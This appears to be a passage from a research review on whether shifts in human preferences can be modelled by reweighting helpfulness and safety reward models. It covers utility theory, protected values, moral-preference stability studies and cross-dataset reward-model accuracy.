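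Ma and colleagues tested a related claim by ranking six reward models by accuracy on their benchmark and comparing this ranking with the quality of the responses each model helped produce. When they used the reward models to train policies, the rank correlation was 0.37. Random orderings of six models would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. On a measure that gives most weight to the top of the ranking, their benchmark scored 0.93 out of 1, while two earlier benchmarks scored 0.66 and 0.70. Their benchmark may therefore be useful for finding the best reward models, but these results are weak support for trusting its full ranking. A language model judged the responses, so the test did not compare the benchmark with human opinion.

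Bose and colleagues explain that such tests rarely involve the users whose choices make up the dataset, because those users are not available to judge the new responses that a trained policy writes. Researchers therefore use automatic judges, many of which were trained on pooled preferences and may undervalue minority tastes.

To confirm that simulated people rank training methods correctly, researchers would need a new study with real people. They could recruit two groups with different priorities, such as people who usually choose cautious medical answers and people who usually choose detailed ones. They would train policies on the first group's labels using several methods, including ordinary DPO with different values of β. The second group would then compare the policies' responses. A simulator with weights fitted to each group would predict the ranking of the methods before anyone saw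 those comparisons.

The study would not be especially expensive. If one method truly wins 55% of comparisons against another, about 800 independent human judgments would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. Comparing all 15 pairs of six methods would therefore take 12,000 judgments, or about $16,000 in annotators' pay at the $1.30 per judgment that Banerjee and colleagues estimated. With only six methods, though, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Repeating the study with other groups and prompts would be more convincing than a single ranking, and would show whether the simulator fails for particular methods, such as those that produce longer answers.

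## Do people's priorities change by reweighting?

A weighted sum that predicts people's choices well today may still predict changes in those choices poorly. Changing α can only represent people giving different weights to their existing concerns. They might instead set a limit they refuse to cross, learn that something they thought safe is dangerous, or start to care about something they had never considered.

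### What stays fixed when α moves

Suppose someone with toothache asks an assistant how many painkillers they can take in a day, and two gold reward models score four possible answers:

| Answer | Helpfulness (r1) | Safety (r2) |
|---|---|---|
| The standard adult dose, with warnings | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Advice to read the packet | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| A plan for combining several drugs | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| A vague home remedy | 0.20 | 0.55 |

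With α = 0.5, simulated users prefer the standard dose to the packet advice. If the experimenter lowers α to 0.2, they prefer the packet advice, which is a believable picture of people becoming more cautious. But they still care only about helpfulness and safety, and they still judge how helpful and how safe each answer is in the same way. At α = 0.2, a gain of 0.1 in safety makes up for a loss of 0.4 in helpfulness, however safe or dangerous the answers are and whatever the question is about.

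### When adding scores is justified

The case for adding scores comes from multi-attribute utility theory, which decision analysts use to compare options that differ in several qualities. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives the standard formula for the value of an option a:

v(a) = k₁v₁(a) + k₂v₂(a) + … + kₙvₙ(a).

Each function v scores one quality, and each k is a weight. A mixed reward has the same form, with reward models as the functions. The functions can be curved, so the tenth useful detail in an answer can add less to the score than the first.

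Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the conditions for this formula in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). With three or more qualities, the main condition is that how people trade some of them off against each other doesn't depend on the levels of the rest. Most people would accept a longer answer about treating a burn if it were more thorough. But a thorough answer about making a bomb is worse than a vague one, so the value of thoroughness depends on how dangerous the answer is.

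With only two qualities, that condition is too weak, so a different one replaces it. Suppose that, among very safe answers, people would give up as much safety to raise helpfulness from 0.2 to 0.3 as to raise it from 0.7 to 0.9. Among less safe answers, the two improvements must still be worth the same amount of safety as each other, though that amount can differ from the amount among very safe answers.

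Averaging the scores of a policy's responses requires a stronger condition, because users face a gamble when a policy samples its responses. One policy might be helpful and safe half the time and neither the other half, while another is helpful but unsafe half the time and safe but useless the other half. Both have the same average mixed reward at every α. Someone who thinks a convincing, detailed and dangerous answer is the worst outcome would prefer the first policy, and no weighted average can represent that preference.

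Even when these conditions fail, a weighted sum can be a fair approximation for answers of similar quality. If people's preferences vary smoothly with the two scores, they are close to linear over a small enough region, just as a short piece of a curve is close to a straight line. Monat mentions a related argument that narrow ranges make it less risky to assume the independence condition holds.

But the approximate weights can differ from one region to another. Someone whose preferences follow the geometric mix with equal weights chooses as if α were about 0.67 near an answer that scores 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, and as if α were about 0.33 near an answer with the scores reversed. If a company's models became more helpful and less safe over the years, a researcher who fitted new weights each year would wrongly conclude that this person had come to care more about safety, when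 only the answers had changed.

### Limits that no weight reproduces

Suppose a user rejects any answer with a safety score below 0.5 and otherwise gives helpfulness and safety equal weight. This user prefers the standard dose to the packet advice, and a mixed reward reproduces that choice only if α is above 0.33. The user also prefers the vague home remedy to the plan for combining drugs, because the plan's safety score is below 0.5. A mixed reward reproduces that choice only if α is below 0.11. No single α reproduces both choices, and geometric mixing fails on the same two pairs.

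The user could become more cautious by raising the limit from 0.5 to 0.75, which rules out the standard dose. Raising the limit flips the label on a pair only if one of the answers has a safety score between the two limits. Lowering α can also flip the label on a pair of very safe answers, so it would make a policy avoid tiny risks that the user still doesn't mind.

In lexicographic choice, an extreme version of such a limit, a person compares answers on safety alone and considers helpfulness only to break ties. When both qualities vary continuously, no numerical score can reproduce these choices, whether or not it is a weighted sum.

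Psychologists have studied such refusals as "protected values" and "sacred values". In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) describe protected values as those that people resist trading off against other values, especially economic ones. They propose that these values are absolute rules about actions rather than consequences, which implies that the amount of harm matters little. A person with a rule against giving dangerous medical advice might object as strongly to an answer that could hurt one reader as to an answer that could hurt ten, whereas a weighted sum normally treats more harm as worse.

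People react strongly when others break these rules. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) found in experiments that trade-offs that put a price on sacred values provoked moral outrage, and that people tried to reaffirm their own values afterwards. Sacred values may also last. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* studied 30 supporters of an Al Qaeda associate, a small and very unusual sample, and found that the values they held sacred were largely the same six months later (a correlation of 0.90).

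Other evidence suggests that these limits are less absolute than people say. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) weakened some of people's protected values by asking them to think of counterexamples. A person who says that no economic gain could justify cutting down an old forest may not have thought about every possible gain. Tetlock (2003) writes in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone describes it as routine or tragic. This suggests that the way a choice is presented can move a limit without changing the scores.

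Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, argue that people have a mental system for balancing conflicting moral values. This is evidence against absolute limits, but it doesn't imply a constant rate of exchange. If each gain in one value meant giving up a fixed amount of another, someone with a constant rate would choose an extreme unless the two rates matched. People who choose a compromise probably care more about each value when they have less of it. A sum of functions can describe that only if the functions are curved.

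None of these experiments tested how people react to an assistant's answers, so it is unknown how many users have firm limits in that setting. Still, the evidence supports including some users with such limits in a simulation.

### Importance depends on the question and the options

People who say that safety matters more than price are usually not thinking about a particular difference in safety or price. In Monat's example, a buyer chooses between cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and gives price 70% of the weight. If an analyst rescales every quality to run from 0 to 10, the cheapest car gets 10 for price and the most expensive gets 0. The cheapest car then wins, although it is only $200 cheaper than the most expensive and no better than the others on fuel economy, performance or style. To correct for the narrow range of prices, the analyst has to cut the weight on price to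 about 18%, and then the most expensive car wins.

Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, tested whether people make this correction themselves. In one method, people directly rated how important each quality was. In another, called swing weighting, they rated the importance of going from the worst to the best level on offer. In a third, they said how much of one quality they would trade for another. Monat gives Fischer's results on an index where 0 means no correction and 1 means a full correction: 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, also found that people adjusted their weights too little.

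A survey in which more users call safety "very important" than last year is therefore weak evidence that α has changed. The users may be thinking of a different range of dangers, perhaps because of a recent news story. A better survey would ask people to choose between the same pairs of answers each year.

Monat's conclusion is more favorable to reweighting. He argues that people have lasting ideas of how important each quality is and don't like to change them to suit the options at hand. He therefore recommends combining ordinary importance ratings with a scale that runs from the worst level a person can imagine to the best. For reward models, the closest equivalent is to standardize each score once over the whole dataset. This makes a constant α more plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that people trade helpfulness for safety at the same rate in every conversation.

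An attribute can seem to matter more for some prompts than for others even when its weight is fixed. Safety rarely affects the choice between two pancake recipes, for instance, because both are about equally safe. The weights themselves would have to change if, for example, users accepted a loss of 0.2 in safety for a gain of 0.2 in helpfulness when the question was about gardening, but not when it was about medicine.

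We can't tell from choices alone whether such users apply a different weight to medical questions or judge the same loss of safety to be larger, because both have the same effect on the labels. The distinction doesn't matter for simulating today's choices, but it does for simulating a change. News about a dangerous drug, for example, might change how people score medical answers without changing their general attitude to risk.

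### New meanings and new concerns

Suppose medical authorities halve the recommended dose of the painkiller. The answer with the old dose is now dangerous, and less helpful because it is wrong. Its scores might fall from 0.90 and 0.70 to 0.30 and 0.20. At α = 0.5, users would then prefer the vague home remedy. They care about helpfulness and safety as much as before, but the functions r1 and r2 have changed.

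No change of α could have flipped that pair, because both old reward models scored the standard dose higher. This gives researchers a way to test for reweighting with real people. They could pick pairs where all their reward models score the same option higher, ask people to choose, and ask the same people again after a suspected change in priorities. If the majority choice changes on many of these pairs, and more often than when people simply repeat the task, reweighting can't be the whole explanation. Either the qualities have taken on new meanings, or people have started to care about something else. If a reward model never measured its quality properly, its scores could conflict with people's choices both times, but that wouldn't explain why the choices changed.

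Another test uses pairs on which the reward models disagree. If α falls from 0.5 to 0.2, exactly the pairs whose flipping point α* lies between those values should flip. If people's choices flip on pairs with α* near 0.1 and 0.4 but not on those near 0.3, no single change of α explains the pattern. Researchers would need many human labels per pair to separate this pattern from noise.

A concern that nobody had during training is harder to simulate. Suppose a leak of medical records makes users object to answers that ask about their health history. An experimenter can represent this by adding a third reward model, r3, for privacy, with zero weight in training and a positive weight in the test. Real developers couldn't have done the same, because they would have had no privacy score to include.

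Training can still affect privacy by accident. For the ideal policy, if training changes the reference policy only slightly, the change in the average of r3 is approximately

Cov(r3, r_α0) / β,

where the covariance is between the two scores across the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. If privacy is unrelated to the training reward, training hardly affects it. But answers that ask about a user's history may well be more helpful. If the two rewards have standard deviations of 0.2 and a correlation of −0.5, and β = 0.5, then training lowers the average privacy score by about 0.04. The experimenter should report this correlation, because a third reward that closely resembles the first two isn't much of a new concern.

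### How steady are people's choices?

The most detailed evidence on changing choices comes from studies of who should receive a kidney transplant. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between two invented patients. Participants made 60 such choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The patients differed in details such as the years of life they would gain, their dependents and their time on the waiting list. The analysis covered 19 people in one study and 52 in another. Six of the choices appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and of their details shuffled.

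When one patient had a clear advantage, people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. On the controversial choices in the larger study, they gave it 86 to 88% of the time. Allowing for differences between participants, this means two answers by the same person to the same controversial question would differ roughly a fifth of the time. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly consistent. Haste doesn't seem to be the cause, since people took longer when they departed from their usual answer. They were least consistent when a weighted sum fitted to their choices gave the two patients similar scores, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts for someone whose priorities never change.

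Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each person's choices in each session. They then measured how often two models picked the same patient, across all possible pairs:

| Models compared | Smaller study | Larger study |
|---|---|---|
| Two sessions with the same person | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Two different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Two sessions with a simulated person who never breaks a fixed rule | 88.3% | 88.6% |

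They interpret the gap between the real people and the simulated one as evidence that people changed how they decided. But the simulated person never made an inconsistent choice, even on close calls. A simulated person with fixed weights and a realistic amount of noise would be a better comparison, and the models of that person's sessions would also agree less than 88% of the time. The table probably also understates how much people resemble themselves, because the models in the middle row learned from all of a person's sessions and were therefore less noisy than those in the top row, which learned from one session each.

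The simulated person followed a lexicographic rule. In the smaller study, they gave the kidney to the patient with more dependents and broke ties by drinking, then criminal history, then years of life gained. Each feature had only three possible levels, so weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1 per level reproduce the rule exactly, because one step on any feature outweighs the largest possible differences on all the later ones combined. A weighted sum that perfectly predicts choices between such patients therefore does not prove that people trade one feature against another.

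Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions. There were again 60 choices per session, this time between patients with eight features. On average, people departed from their usual answer to repeated questions 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the question. The researchers fitted new weights to each person's choices in each session and divided people into four groups, according to whether their answers and their fitted models were more or less stable than the median:

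| Answers | Fitted models | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Relied more on their most important feature |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features, with large changes in their weights |

The first two groups are the best evidence here for reweighting. Nearly half the participants gradually shifted weight toward one consideration, and most of them answered the repeated questions consistently. Keswani and colleagues point out that participants may have been working out what they thought, or may just have been getting tired. Developers might want a model to follow changes that come from reflection but not those that come from fatigue, and they can't tell the two apart from choices alone.

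The last group is harder to interpret. Sixty choices are not many for estimating eight weights, especially when a person chooses inconsistently, so the fitted weights would vary even if the real ones stayed the same. The reported change in this group's weights grew strongly with the number of sessions, but the measure adds up the squared changes from one session to the next, so it can only grow.

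Predictions that get worse with time are a better clue, because random inconsistency alone would make them equally bad throughout. Predictions for the last group did get worse, and the decline was statistically significant for models trained on three of the four sessions tested. If the published regression uses natural logarithms, it implies that the error rate for models trained on the first session rose from about 27% early in the second session to about 31% by the end of the fifth. For the most stable group, it rose from about 15% to 17%. Both increases are small compared with the error rate at the start.

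Neither study compared a model whose weights drift gradually with one whose weights stay fixed on choices not used to fit either model, so it is unclear whether changing weights describe these people better than constant weights and noise. Participants also saw the same features with the same definitions every time, so no new concern could appear and no feature could take on a new meaning. Keswani and colleagues held their sessions about two days apart, with nothing in between to give people a reason to change their minds. A similar study over several years, with people judging answers from an assistant, might find much larger changes of a different kind.

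### Moving between real datasets

Researchers can avoid invented preferences by training on one real preference dataset and testing on another. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, did this with six datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They were mainly studying whether a large reward model can learn from labels produced by a smaller one. For comparison, they also trained large reward models on each dataset's original labels. These are some of the results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters:

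| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Accuracy of a model trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | 73.5% | 77.3% |
| HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | 61.0% | 72.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Anthropic Harmless | 64.9% | 72.5% |
| Anthropic Harmless | Anthropic Harmless | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Anthropic Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 89.3% |

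The accuracy of the model trained on HelpSteer3 fell 18.4 points when it was tested on Anthropic Helpful instead of HelpSteer3. Even a model trained on Anthropic Helpful was right only 72.6% of the time there, so 6.7 of those points reflect a harder test. The other 11.7 come from training on a different dataset, a loss that averaged 5.2 points across all such changes of dataset and two families of models.

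A reward model can also do better on a dataset it wasn't trained on. The model trained on Anthropic Harmless scored 20 points higher on PKU-SafeRLHF than on its own dataset, and it even beat the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. This is probably because the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF are easier to tell apart, and models learn the distinction better from Anthropic Harmless, which has more training pairs. It is less likely that the model's preferences suited the people behind PKU-SafeRLHF better than their own labels did.

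Le and colleagues acknowledge that several things change at once in these tests. Prompts in HelpSteer3 average 565 tokens and preferred responses 389, compared with 162 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. The labels also come from different sources. HelpSteer3 combines graded judgments from several annotators, Anthropic's annotators picked the better response, and GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback. Any of these differences could lower accuracy, even if both groups of annotators have the same values.

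To isolate the effect of annotators' values, researchers could follow one dataset's procedure for recruiting and instructing annotators, then have those annotators relabel a few thousand pairs from the other dataset. If the new labels disagreed with the old ones more often than annotators from the same project disagree with each other, the two groups would have applied different standards. The prompts and responses would be identical, so they couldn't explain the difference, but the instructions could, unless the researchers gave both groups the same ones.

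### Richer simulations

Experimenters can simulate most of these other changes and still know the true preferences. The simplest addition is to let the weight depend on the prompt. For example, α could start at 0.7 for all prompts and then fall to 0.3 only for medical ones. For a fixed policy, two average scores per type of prompt are enough to calculate every result. The experimenter should report each type separately, because if 5% of the test prompts are medical, a large loss on them would hardly show in the overall average.

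Limits are almost as easy to add. The experimenter can subtract a penalty from the mixed reward of any response whose safety score is below 0.5, then raise the limit to 0.75 for the test. If scores range from 0 to 1 and the higher-scoring response always wins, a penalty above 1 is enough. Sampled labels are noisier and need a larger penalty; with a penalty of 5, users choose a response above the limit over one below it at least 98% of the time. The experimenter must also decide what users do when both responses are below the limit. Because the size of the penalty is arbitrary and can dominate the average reward, the share of the policy's responses below the new limit is a more useful result than the average reward.

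To change what counts as harmful, the experimenter has to replace a reward function. Son and colleagues did this when they switched from PairRM to ArmoRM. A more controlled method would be to write a new rule, such as the lower dose in the toothache example, relabel the training pairs it affects, and train a second safety model on the result. The old and new safety models should agree on everything else, which the experimenter can check on unrelated prompts. Replacing the old safety model with the new one would produce flips on pairs where the old reward models agreed.

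Surveys can supply real people's preferences. Son and colleagues used them to simulate a gradual move from American opinion to that of another country, but nobody in that simulation changes their mind. Surveys that repeat the same questions in the same country every few years would be a better source for changes over time. Researchers could train on one year's answers, test on a later year's, and check whether any reweighting of the available reward models reproduces the difference. Survey questions are usually about opinions, so researchers would still need people to compare an assistant's answers before applying the result to chatbots.
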